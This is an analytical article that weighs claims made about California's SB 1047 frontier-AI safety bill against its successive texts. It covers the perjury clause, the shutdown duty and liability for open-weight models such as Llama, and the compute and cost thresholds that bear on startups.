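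The page also quoted an example from Dean Ball, the Mercatus Center researcher who later helped write one of the AIPI polls, in which a hacker asks a chatbot to write a professional-sounding email and uses it to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. Ball wrote that the AI company "might be investigated for perjury", and compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. But a company can commit perjury only by swearing to something it knows is false, whatever a customer does with its product. Under the July text, the email would also probably not have led to a critical harm, because the bill's provision on cyberattacks covered only models that gave "precise instructions" for one.

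*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, quotes a critic who made the most extreme version of the claim, that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" to jail developers "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Under the bill's July text, the division could review certificates, issue guidance and advise the attorney general, but it could not arrest or prosecute anyone.

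### What counts as perjury in California

Section 118 of the California Penal Code applies to anyone who certifies something under penalty of perjury, whether they sign inside or outside the state. Moving the chief technology officer to Texas would therefore not have helped. The standard instruction that judges give to juries, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), sets out what prosecutors must prove about a certificate:

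- The defendant certified it under penalty of perjury, in circumstances where the law allows this.
- The defendant willfully stated that information was true while knowing it was false.
- The information was material, meaning roughly that it mattered to the purpose of the statement.
- The defendant knew that the statement was under penalty of perjury.
- The defendant intended to certify falsely.
- The defendant signed the certificate and delivered it to someone else, intending it to circulate as true.

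"Willfully" means only that the person acted willingly or on purpose, which is also true of someone who signs a document containing an honest mistake. Knowledge and intent distinguish a lie from an error. Under the Judicial Council's instruction, jurors must acquit a defendant who actually believed the statement was true, "even if the defendant's belief was mistaken". The instruction does not say that the belief must have been reasonable.

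Other rules make a conviction even harder. Prosecutors cannot prove that a statement was false with one witness's testimony alone; they need other evidence, such as documents. If they allege several false statements, all the jurors must agree on at least one. A defendant who tried to correct a false statement can cite that as evidence that they did not intend to deceive. However, prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant knew the information was material. Section 126 of the California Penal Code sets the sentence for perjury at two, three or four years.

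Section 125 of the California Penal Code should worry people who sign statements without checking them, because it treats stating something without qualification when you do not know whether it is true as equivalent to stating something you know is false. In the public debate over SB 1047, people rarely mentioned this rule, although it gave opponents a better argument than most of the ones they used.

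### Who could have been convicted

Suppose a company tests its model thoroughly, finds no sign that it could help anyone make a biological weapon, and certifies that the risk is low. A year later, a terrorist removes the model's safeguards and uses it to kill thousands of people. Y Combinator's founders described this situation. The officer who signed the certificate was wrong but did not commit perjury, because the officer believed it was true when signing it. The state might have sued the company under the bill's civil provisions, but nobody would have gone to prison for the mistaken certificate.

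A careless officer is a harder case. Suppose the chief technology officer certifies that the company ran every test in its protocol, but staff had skipped half of them. If the head of safety had said the tests were finished and the officer believed it, the false certificate is another honest mistake. If the officer signed without knowing whether the tests had been run, the certificate could be equivalent to a deliberate lie under section 125.

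In *People v. Bass* (1959), California appeals judge Fourt showed how a reckless statement might count as perjury. A man on trial for possessing narcotics had sworn that a doctor gave him the drugs and a prescription, but the doctor testified to not having seen him at the time. The man argued on appeal that he had been drunk and had relied on the prescription form. Fourt wrote that he had at least spoken "rashly and recklessly" about something he did not know to be true, which "might well constitute perjury". The case offered opponents of SB 1047 only limited support, because the trial court had already rejected the man's claim that he did not lie knowingly. Fourt also distinguished him from someone who had made an honest mistake.

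The July text would also have put a careless officer at risk because the yearly certificate had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including which materials the officer had reviewed. An officer who had reviewed nothing would have had to admit it or knowingly lie. The same requirement could have protected a careful officer. Section 125 applies only to unqualified statements, and an officer who explained that a conclusion rested on certain reports and tests would have qualified it.

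The clearest case of perjury would have been an officer certifying that a model had passed its safety tests when the company's own results showed that it gave workable instructions for making a nerve agent. The officer would have knowingly lied about what the certificate was meant to reveal, intending the state to believe the lie. Leaving the test out would probably have been perjury too, since the certificate had to report the outcome of the company's assessment. The bill would have protected an employee who told the attorney general, but prosecutors would still have needed test records or emails to support the employee's account.

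The officer who hid the test could therefore have been convicted, and the careless one possibly. The honest one could not.

### Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz

Wiener first answered the claim in his July 1 letter to the two firms. He called Y Combinator's sentence "categorically false" and a "scare tactic" meant to make founders think they would go to jail if something went wrong with a model. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote, and neither are wrong predictions about a model's performance or harms that result from the model. He pointed out that people already face perjury charges for lying on tax returns and driver's license applications.

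Wiener was right about honest developers, but he also exaggerated when he accused the firms of generating fear about "criminal exposure that simply does not exist in the bill". According to the official summary printed with the July 3 text, the bill would expand "the scope of the crime of perjury", and Wiener wrote in his next paragraph that people who intentionally lied to the government would be criminally liable. He also described perjury as an intentional lie and did not mention section 125, so his account left out officers who were careless rather than dishonest.

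In its August 2 reply, Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct". This differed sharply from Midha's remark about punishing developers for what users do. The firm still argued that the proper standard was "willfulness", which it defined as a willingness to act and knowledge of the relevant facts. It took this definition from California's general jury instructions, but the specific instruction on perjury also requires an intention to certify falsely.

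The firm then made a more careful argument about what officers would have to swear to. Officers would have to judge which harms a model might reasonably cause and how large they might be, and the firm feared they could face criminal charges for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". This overstated the danger, because the July text asked only about harms the model might *reasonably* cause, and an officer who left out a far-fetched risk in good faith would not have been lying.

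The firm also predicted, more convincingly, that lawyers would tell companies to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. It cited a study of financial reporting by Joost Impink and colleagues, who found that beyond a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. If AI companies had reacted in the same way, the state might have received long certificates with little useful information, even if nobody was ever charged.

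The reply also contained two slips. Andreessen Horowitz objected that developers would have to certify a product's risks "even before those products are made commercially available". Earlier versions of the bill did require this, but under the July text the first certificate was due after release. The firm also described its own earlier statement as a warning about liability for "startups and their founders", but the phrase in both the June interview and Wiener's letter was "model developers". The firm may have been quoting another of its publications, but the change made startups sound like the bill's target.

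A Brookings commentary sided with Wiener on the meaning of perjury in late September, two days before the veto. It argued that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even less often, because intent is hard to prove, but it gave no figures. The widely read blog Astral Codex Ten made much the same argument in its post *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*.

Convictions are rare, which should reassure honest executives but also weakens the case for having the clause, because a penalty that prosecutors hardly ever use may not do much to deter dishonest ones. Brookings thought that the clause would mainly have emphasized the need to tell the truth and that removing it might make little difference. It also acknowledged critics' warning that an ambitious prosecutor could use the clause against a company. That is a reasonable worry about any criminal law, though the prosecutor would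 still have had to prove the officer's state of mind.

### The best case against the clause

The perjury clause was harshest in the early versions of the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March text, shows that a developer claiming the exemption before training had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, even after later modifications. The developer also had to certify this "positive safety determination" under penalty of perjury. Brookings acknowledged that it is difficult to find out everything a finished model can do. Certifying a model's abilities before training it would have been even harder.

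Even so, the March text did not require developers to certify that a model was safe. A developer that could not make that determination could still train the model if it adopted the bill's safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained. A developer that made the determination in good faith but was wrong would still have counted as complying, as long as it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until it met the other requirements. The test was whether developers could reasonably exclude misuse, although the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* complained that they would have to "guarantee" against it.

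On June 18, the Assembly privacy committee voted to abolish the certificate required before training, and the new text appeared on June 20. Y Combinator sent its letter the next day. The founders may have had the old text in mind when they signed, but even that text did not make it a crime to fail to foresee harm.

Some of the uncertainty remained after the June amendments. A signing officer still had to swear that the company had complied with the bill, and therefore that its protections were "appropriate in light of the risks" and its safeguards "reasonable". *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an article published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that even leading researchers disagree about which protections would be appropriate. It called this a "scary situation" for developers, who might face fines or jail for perjury.

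Wiener's comparison with tax returns does not fully answer this objection. People mostly report what they earned and spent on a tax return, while an AI executive would have been swearing to a legal judgment that no court had considered. Section 125 makes the problem worse, since a cautious lawyer would advise against swearing without qualification to something nobody could be sure of. The Frontier Model Division would have set the certificate's format, so companies could not know in advance how much room they would have to explain their doubts.

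The risk of prosecution could have deterred people even if convictions were very unlikely. A criminal investigation is expensive and embarrassing, and some executives might have refused to sign a certification of compliance or delayed a release until their lawyers were satisfied. But this would have affected a few senior people at rich companies, not the startup founders whom Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz were warning.

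From the New World's *Block SB 1047* quoted a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that counties might spend "hundreds of thousands of dollars" on incarceration because of the expansion of perjury. The figure made prison sound like an expected result, but so few companies would have been signing certificates that it is better read as an allowance for possible convictions than as a forecast of them.

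Opponents could defensibly have said that a senior executive at a company training one of the most expensive models might go to prison for knowingly lying in a safety certificate, and just possibly for swearing to something without knowing whether it was true. They could have added that the bill's vague standards made the second danger worse. That would have been a good reason to rewrite the clause, but it would have alarmed far fewer people.

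### Removal in August

Wiener dropped the perjury clause on August 15, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the amended bill 11 to 3, according to the bill history on LegiPlex. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary published by the bill's supporters, lists the "elimination of penalty of perjury" and states that the bill "imposes no new criminal liability". Under the amended bill, developers would send "statements of compliance" to the attorney general. The California Legislature used the same term in its summary of the final bill.

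Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that only civil penalties remained for false statements to the authorities. Brookings described these penalties as California's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. SB 1047 no longer created a crime of its own, though an executive who committed fraud could presumably still have been charged under general criminal law.

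There is no known dated example of a leading opponent repeating the jail claim after the new text appeared. The Chamber of Progress page still carries a warning of four years in prison, but it is undated and may be older than the amendment. Critics of the campaign kept discussing the claim for longer. In *Lies and deception*, published after OpenAI's letter of August 21, Lovely and a co-author called Y Combinator's sentence "flatly untrue" but did not mention that the perjury clause had been removed.

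In SB 53, Wiener's 2025 bill, legislators took a different approach and narrowed the ban on false or misleading statements to exempt those "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The exemption protects a developer whose careful assessment turns out to be wrong, but not an executive who signs a statement without checking it.

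## The claim that the bill would end open-source AI

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it loses control of them. People who have downloaded a copy can keep running it after the company withdraws the original, and they can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can watch for misuse, ban customers, fix faults and switch the model off. SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against misuse and be able to shut models down, and these requirements would have been hardest to meet for open-weight models.

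Openness also has safety benefits. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the June 18 hearing, says that people can easily alter open models for nefarious purposes, but that independent experts cannot examine the inner workings of closed ones.

Opponents claimed that nobody could meet the shutdown duty for an open model, that developers would be liable for what others did with their models, and that companies such as Meta would therefore stop releasing weights. Y Combinator's June letter combined these points, saying that the "kill switch" and the safety tests "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Wiener called this claim false. The shutdown claim had some basis in the spring drafts but was wrong about the final bill. The liability claim was partly right about every version, and the prediction that companies would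 stop releasing weights was never tested.

### The shutdown duty

The early drafts gave open-source developers good reason to worry. In the May 16 text, a full shutdown meant stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer "within the custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill defined "person" to include any individual or company. Read literally, the shutdown requirement would have obliged Meta to be able to switch off a copy on a stranger's computer, which is impossible.

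Before the new wording was published, Wiener said that the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession and promised amendments to make this clear, according to *Wiener*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The California Legislature's June 5 text then replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster.

Mentioning cluster operators raised a new problem, because many people run open models on rented cloud computers. The June 5 text addressed this by exempting models obtained under a license that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately. An ordinary open license, which anyone can accept, would presumably have qualified. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* presented the exemption as an answer to open-source developers. CalChamber rightly complained that it was needlessly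 hard to interpret.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then rewrote the definition of a full shutdown in the text printed on June 20. It now meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The committee explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model instead of the model itself, and wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy".

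But the new wording was less clear than the old on the most important point, whether the definition covered copies outside the developer's control. The phrase "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives. A downloaded copy counted as a derivative because it was an "unmodified copy", so it should have been exempt. However, the same weights on someone else's computer were arguably still "a covered model", and the definition did not limit covered models to those the developer controlled.

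Andreessen Horowitz made this argument on August 2, a month after Wiener had told the firm that the recent amendments made the exemption "crystal clear". The exemption was still unclear, and Brookings later called its wording ambiguous. A court would probably have sided with Wiener, because the committee had explained what it meant and because his opponents' reading would, oddly, have required Meta to be able to shut down a stranger's exact copy of its model but not a modified one. But a company deciding whether to publish a $100 million model would want more certainty than that.

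Brookings also wrote that versions of the bill before June 20 had "unambiguously required developer control" of the model. That is roughly true of the June 5 text but not of the May 16 text.

The firm's other objections to the kill switch were weaker. It argued that developers cannot know before training whether a model will be covered, so they would have to put a kill switch in every model, and that hackers could exploit it. But a company plans a $100 million training run long in advance and would know it was spending that much. Hackers would have been a real risk if the bill had required a switch inside the model, but the committee had said it did not.

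The California Legislature's amended text of August 22 and the final bill both limited the shutdown duty to "a covered model controlled by a developer". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* of the amended bill explained that developers did not control copies of released weights held by other people, so the duty did not cover those copies. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had repeated the kill-switch argument earlier that month, when it still had some support in the text, but the amendments removed that support.

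### Who would answer for a modified model

The early drafts were also harsh on developers whose models were modified by others. Until June 5, the bill's definition of "derivative model" included any modified copy and clearly excluded only models trained entirely independently. Brookings pointed out that under the May 16 text, a company could alter another company's model indefinitely without becoming responsible for it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis shows that a model's "hazardous capability" included abilities that would appear only after fine-tuning, so a developer could have had to account for dangers brought out by someone else's later training.

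Legislators then changed the rule three times in less than three months:

| Text (2024) | Copies the developer had to be able to shut down | When responsibility passed to the company that fine-tuned the model |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Those in the possession or control of "a person" | No threshold |
| June 5 | Those held by the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exemption for open licenses | Fine-tuning with more than 25% of the original training compute |
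| June 20 and July 3 | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controlled | Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August 22 and final | Only models and derivatives the developer controlled | Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million |

The 25% rule rested on the intuitive idea that whoever did a large enough share of the training was responsible for the result. Others could apply it only if they knew how much compute the original developer had used, so the June 5 text also required developers to provide that information. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained that the disclosure let others calculate the threshold by dividing the original developer's compute by four.

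The fixed threshold that replaced it in June, 3 × 10^25 operations, was easier to apply. It is 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as much, so responsibility for the largest models would have passed to the fine-tuner after proportionally much less fine-tuning.

Even 3% is far more fine-tuning than it takes to change how a model behaves. The Assembly privacy committee illustrated this with figures for GPT-4, some of them leaked and possibly unreliable. OpenAI apparently trained the model on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. But the company said its models began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data. Brookings reported that people could strip the safeguards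 from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

Almost everyone who modified an open model would therefore have stayed far below the threshold, and the original developer would have remained responsible for guarding against what they might do. The opponents' complaint about downstream misuse was strongest on this point. The committee partly agreed, and responded by letting the Frontier Model Division revise the threshold starting in 2027.

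#### The $10 million threshold

On August 15, Wiener announced a $10 million cost threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning would not have been considered a developer. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* described the threshold as permanent, because no government agency could have changed it. Only a company's own fine-tuning would have counted, so a startup would not have inherited the computing that earlier users had put into a model.

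Under the California Legislature's final text, responsibility would have moved only if the fine-tuning met the $10 million threshold and also used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That much computing cost far more than $10 million in 2024, so the new threshold would have made little immediate difference. It would have mattered later if computing became much cheaper or the state lowered the compute figure.

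The change also left a gap in the bill. The final definition of a covered model derivative included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy stripped of its safeguards for $2.50 was neither a covered model nor a covered model derivative. Nobody seems to have intended this. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, understood the amendment to leave the original model's developer responsible for cheap fine-tuning. The rest of the bill supports that reading, since it still required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and required courts to interpret it liberally. But a company defending itself in court would have pointed to the gap.

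#### What developers would have been liable for

Even under the strictest drafts, developers would not have been automatically liable whenever somebody misused a model. The attorney general would have had to show that the developer had broken one of the bill's rules, for example by failing to put reasonable safeguards in place. The August amendments narrowed liability further by excluding harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or "materially enabled". If a terrorist could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the developer of the open model would not have been responsible.

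Some opponents claimed much more than the bill's text supported. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way will be subject to the law", because the definition of a derivative set no minimum amount of modification. But the safety duties applied to developers, and under the July text a small modification did not make someone a developer. The firm's objection that the fine-tuning rule had no cost threshold was better supported, and the August amendments added one.

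*The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, an opponent's post written after those amendments, said the state would fine researchers who published open models "enough to bankrupt any individual or small company". Like CalChamber's poll question, this claim omitted how much a covered model would have cost to train. The post also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's objection that the bill applied liability to downstream use. That objection was more accurate, since a developer could have been sued for failing to prepare for such use.

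Wiener made the protection sound broader than it was. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported him as saying that developers would not be responsible if someone tweaked an open model into what was effectively a different one. Under the final text, this was true only of very large changes. A cheap change could also make a safe model dangerous, and the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent that.

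### What the bill would have meant for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest open model, in July 2024, while the legislature was considering the bill. Training a model of this kind takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text: two to process the text and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta reported 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives:

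6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

The compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B was 38% of the 10^26 threshold, so it would not have been a covered model. Meta could have released it as it did, without the safety protocol, audit or shutdown capability that the bill required for covered models.

In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz counted Llama 3.1 405B among at least three existing models that exceeded the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. Meta had trained Llama from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26 operations.

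A startup that spent $50,000 fine-tuning Llama would have had no duties under the bill either, since Llama was not a covered model. Even if Llama had been covered, the startup would have done too little fine-tuning to have any duties. Meta reported that training Llama took about 31 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour, $50,000 buys 20,000 hours, or roughly 2.5 × 10^22 operations at the efficiency of Meta's training run. Reaching the compute threshold would have taken about 1,200 times as much fine-tuning and cost about $60 million.

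The final bill would have covered a larger successor. If Meta had trained a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the training would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations and, at the same price and efficiency, cost about $240 million. Meta would then have had all the duties of a covered model's developer, from the safety protocol to the yearly audit. Its tests would have had to account for what people might do to the model after release, and it would have had to keep the weights private if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

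The bill would not have required Meta to be able to shut down other people's copies. If Meta had broken the rules and someone had died as a result, it could have faced a civil penalty of up to about $24 million for a first violation, and the state could also have sought damages. The startup with $50,000 to spend would still have had no obligations to the state. The risk to the startup was that Meta might decide not to publish the successor.

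#### Open models in 2025

Most leading open-weight models of 2025 were much further below the threshold than Llama 3.1 405B. Many use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parameters process each token, so the compute estimate counts only those. The figures below come from the developers' published parameter and token counts.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
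|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |

These estimates leave out later training, such as reinforcement learning, but it would have had to use an enormous amount of compute to change the result. Even Llama 4 Behemoth, a much bigger model that Meta previewed in April 2025 without releasing its weights, reaches only about half the threshold, based on 288 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion training tokens.

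The most likely exception was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The research group Epoch AI estimated its training compute at several times the threshold, and Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would release the weights in about six months. Musk had endorsed SB 1047, and xAI might have been among the first companies to face its rules for open models.

Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, open models would go from the training compute of Qwen3-235B to the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in a little over two years, or by about the middle of 2027. To be covered, they would also have had to cost more than $100 million to train, which becomes less likely as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047 would not have ended open-source AI as it existed in 2024 or 2025, but it could have affected the largest open models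 of the following years.

### Would companies have stopped releasing weights?

In June 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on social media that governments should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. He argued that making developers liable for bad uses of products built on their work would stop them from distributing open-source AI, which would hurt academic research and startups. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) listed him among the critics who said the bill was neither simple nor narrow.

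LeCun worked for Meta, the company with the most to lose, but his argument doesn't depend on that. A company that gives a model away earns little from each extra user, so even a small legal risk may outweigh the benefit of releasing it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* described the result opponents feared most, in which Meta would close its models and startups that could not afford to train their own would have none to use.

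The AI Alliance's complaint about technically infeasible requirements fairly described the shutdown duty in the May 16 version of the bill, but was less fair to the final version, which mostly required reasonable care. Still, nobody has found a reliable way to stop people from removing an open model's safeguards, so a developer whose model was dangerous without them might have had no safe way to publish it.

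Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told Goldman that the bill's aim of making developers more accountable matched positions Hugging Face had taken before. But he objected that public or philanthropic organizations and coalitions of researchers also train models, which help people understand the technology. The final bill made no exception for nonprofits, and its definition of a "person" included any nongovernmental "group of persons acting in concert". Few, if any, research coalitions had $100 million to spend on one training run, but one that did would have faced the same rules as Meta.

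Andreessen Horowitz also said that the bill contained no real protections for open source. The July text would have created an advisory committee on open-source AI, and the firm feared that the committee's guidelines could only add to developers' burdens. Wiener had presented the committee as a way to support open-source developers. The final bill omitted the committee but reserved one of the nine seats on the Board of Frontier Models for a member of the open-source community.

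Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, disagreed with LeCun. Lessig had spent decades defending free software and had helped found Creative Commons, which provides free licenses for sharing creative work. But in a July 2024 essay for *The Economist*, he argued that not all AI models should be freely available, because more capable models carry a greater risk of catastrophe.

LeCun and Lessig disagreed mainly about whether open models could become dangerous enough to justify holding them back. If open models never become that dangerous, SB 1047 would have added paperwork and legal risk for no benefit. If they do, LeCun's proposal to regulate applications has a serious weakness, because someone planning a biological attack will not obey rules about how to use a model. Since nobody can take the weights back once they are public, the release decision may be the last point at which a law can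 make a difference.

The final bill would have applied at that point. It would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with no exception for open weights. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could also have compared the developer's safety protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. That comparison might have favored closed developers, who can monitor and block their users. But Brookings argued that existing negligence law may already require similar care, in which case the bill would have changed less than either side thought.

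Because Newsom vetoed the bill, no company had to decide whether to release a model under these rules, and Meta's later actions are only indirect evidence of their likely effect. In February 2025, Meta published a safety framework committing it to hold back models that would significantly increase the risk of certain catastrophic cyberattacks or biological and chemical attacks. That July, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta was reconsidering open release without SB 1047, so if the bill had become law and Meta had then closed its largest models, it would have been hard to tell how much the law had contributed.

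## The claim that the bill would drive startups out of California

Most startups would have had no duties under SB 1047, but their founders and investors warned that it would damage the economy they depended on. Y Combinator's founders wrote in June that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent", Politico reported. CalMatters quoted similar warnings from Meta and Google.

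Andreessen Horowitz made the fullest economic case against the bill in its August letter to Wiener. The firm argued that startups would have to pay outside lawyers to interpret vague duties, while large companies already had lawyers on staff, and that auditors would have no agreed benchmarks for AI safety. It predicted that many startups would soon spend enough on training to exceed the bill's thresholds and that developers would leave the state, and said Chinese companies were already catching up. Other opponents warned of conflicting state laws.

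These warnings continued after the August amendments. When NVCA (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on September 12, it predicted high compliance costs and lost investment but did not mention any provision of the bill.

### Who could spend $100 million on one model

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million. As evidence, it said many had raised more than that from investors. But the bill's threshold applied to the cost of the computing used to train a single model, and startups also spend their investors' money on salaries, data, experiments and customer service. Mistral, a French startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had raised several hundred million dollars by February 2024, when its chief executive said that training its best model had cost less than $22 million.

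The startups that spent $100 million on a model were not typical. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in mid-2024 that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. Elon Musk's xAI was preparing to train on a similar scale. All three had raised billions of dollars. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would have cost only about $77 million to train at the illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour.

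Brookings called the idea that the bill directly applied to startups, small businesses and academics "potentially the most widespread misrepresentation" of it. That was fair for 2024, but Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year. A company that spent $22 million on a model in early 2024 and kept pace with that growth would have spent about $127 million two years later. The bill could therefore have reached a few more startups by 2026, though only those able to spend $100 million on one training run.

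### Whether the thresholds would have caught smaller companies

In the June interview, Midha predicted that better algorithms and cheaper computing would soon let developers match a 10^26-operation model with far fewer resources, so the threshold would "quickly expand to cover many more models". This fear was reasonable for the spring draft, which covered all models above 10^26 operations, whatever their cost, and some below it that could be expected to perform as well, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis.

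Under the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the day before the interview appeared, however, the bill covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A startup that found a way to train an equally capable model with fewer operations would have stayed outside the bill. If computing became cheaper, more startups could have afforded 10^26 operations, but the bill would still have exempted models that cost $100 million or less to train. At $2.50 per chip-hour and Meta's efficiency, 10^26 operations cost about $200 million in 2024. If that price fell by a little more than half, the bill would no longer have covered a model trained with that much computing.

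Andreessen Horowitz nevertheless argued that Moore's Law, the observation that computer chips improve rapidly with little increase in cost, made it a "virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many startups. Cheaper computing would have made newly trained models less likely to be covered. The firm also reported that the number of models trained with more than 10^23 operations had risen from fewer than 10 in 2021 to more than 40 in 2023, but 10^23 operations is a thousandth of the compute the bill required for a model to be covered.

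The thresholds could have become outdated, but the more likely result was that the bill would miss dangerous models that were cheap to train. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, rivaled leading closed models after a final training run that cost about $5.6 million.

Midha also asked whether the $100 million threshold included data, salaries, human feedback and earlier training runs, and said there were no clear answers. The bill counted only computing costs but did not say how to treat failed or preliminary runs, so a company near the threshold would have needed legal advice.

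### Compliance costs and penalties

Andreessen Horowitz, NVCA and OpenAI did not estimate what compliance would cost. If a developer hired ten people to write the safety protocol, run the tests and deal with auditors, at $500,000 a year each including overheads, the team would cost $5 million a year. That is 5% of the $100 million computing cost of the cheapest covered model, or 0.5% of the computing cost of a $1 billion model.

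Compliance would therefore have been a greater burden for a new competitor than for an established one, as Andreessen Horowitz argued. A startup might have kept the cost of a training run just below $100 million to avoid the law. Midha went further and called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out rivals. But Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies best placed to benefit, were lobbying against it.

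The penalties depended on the cost of training a model, not on the developer's revenue. The California Legislature's final text kept the limits of 10% of the computing cost for a first violation and 30% for each later one. These limits would have been $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million model, and $100 million and $300 million for a $1 billion model. The final text allowed penalties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The state could have sought an injunction without showing either, although Brookings wrote that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred.

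These limits did not cap a developer's total liability, because the state could also have sought damages and legal fees. After a cyberattack that caused $500 million in harm, the damages might have been much larger than the penalty. Companies that rented out computing power would have faced smaller penalties for breaking the customer-identification rules: up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations.

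In his July 1 letter, Wiener (2024) made the bill sound milder than it was at the time. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs", but the July text allowed penalties even if no harm had occurred. He more accurately noted that people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, whatever the size of the company.

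Andreessen Horowitz replied that software contracts often prevent customers from suing over purely financial losses. Such a contract might stop a shop from suing over sales it lost because its chatbot failed. But someone injured when an attacker shuts down a power grid has usually signed no contract with the AI developer, and an injury is not a purely financial loss. Existing law already exposed developers to lawsuits over the disasters SB 1047 addressed. The bill would have added specific duties and let the state use its resources to sue.

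### Startups that used other companies' models

Engine (2024), a nonprofit that lobbies for startups, made a stronger argument about costs. It accepted Wiener's point that the bill would initially apply to only a handful of developers, but said he was ignoring everyone who relied on them. Startups benefit when developers compete on price and quality. They benefit even more from open models, which spare them the most expensive part of building a product. If developers trained or released fewer models, startups would have less to build on.

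The bill was unlikely to raise the price of AI models much. OpenAI's annualized revenue was reportedly about $3.4 billion in mid-2024, so even $20 million in annual compliance costs would have been about 0.6% of it. Losing access to models was a more serious risk for startups, especially if Meta had stopped publishing the weights of its largest ones. Engine was right that a law could hurt startups even if it did not apply to them, but nobody showed how large the effect would be.

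Andreessen Horowitz warned that startups might also "suddenly lose access" to a model if the attorney general ordered a shutdown. But only a court could have ordered one, and only after harm or an imminent threat. A shutdown would have hurt startups using the model, as a recall hurts a manufacturer's customers, but few would have wanted to keep using it by then.

Large companies train most of the expensive original AI models, and startups often modify them. The Chamber of Progress misunderstood this. Its campaign page describes derivative models as "favored by large companies" and claims that startups would bear the heavier rules for original ones.

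### Whether leaving would have helped

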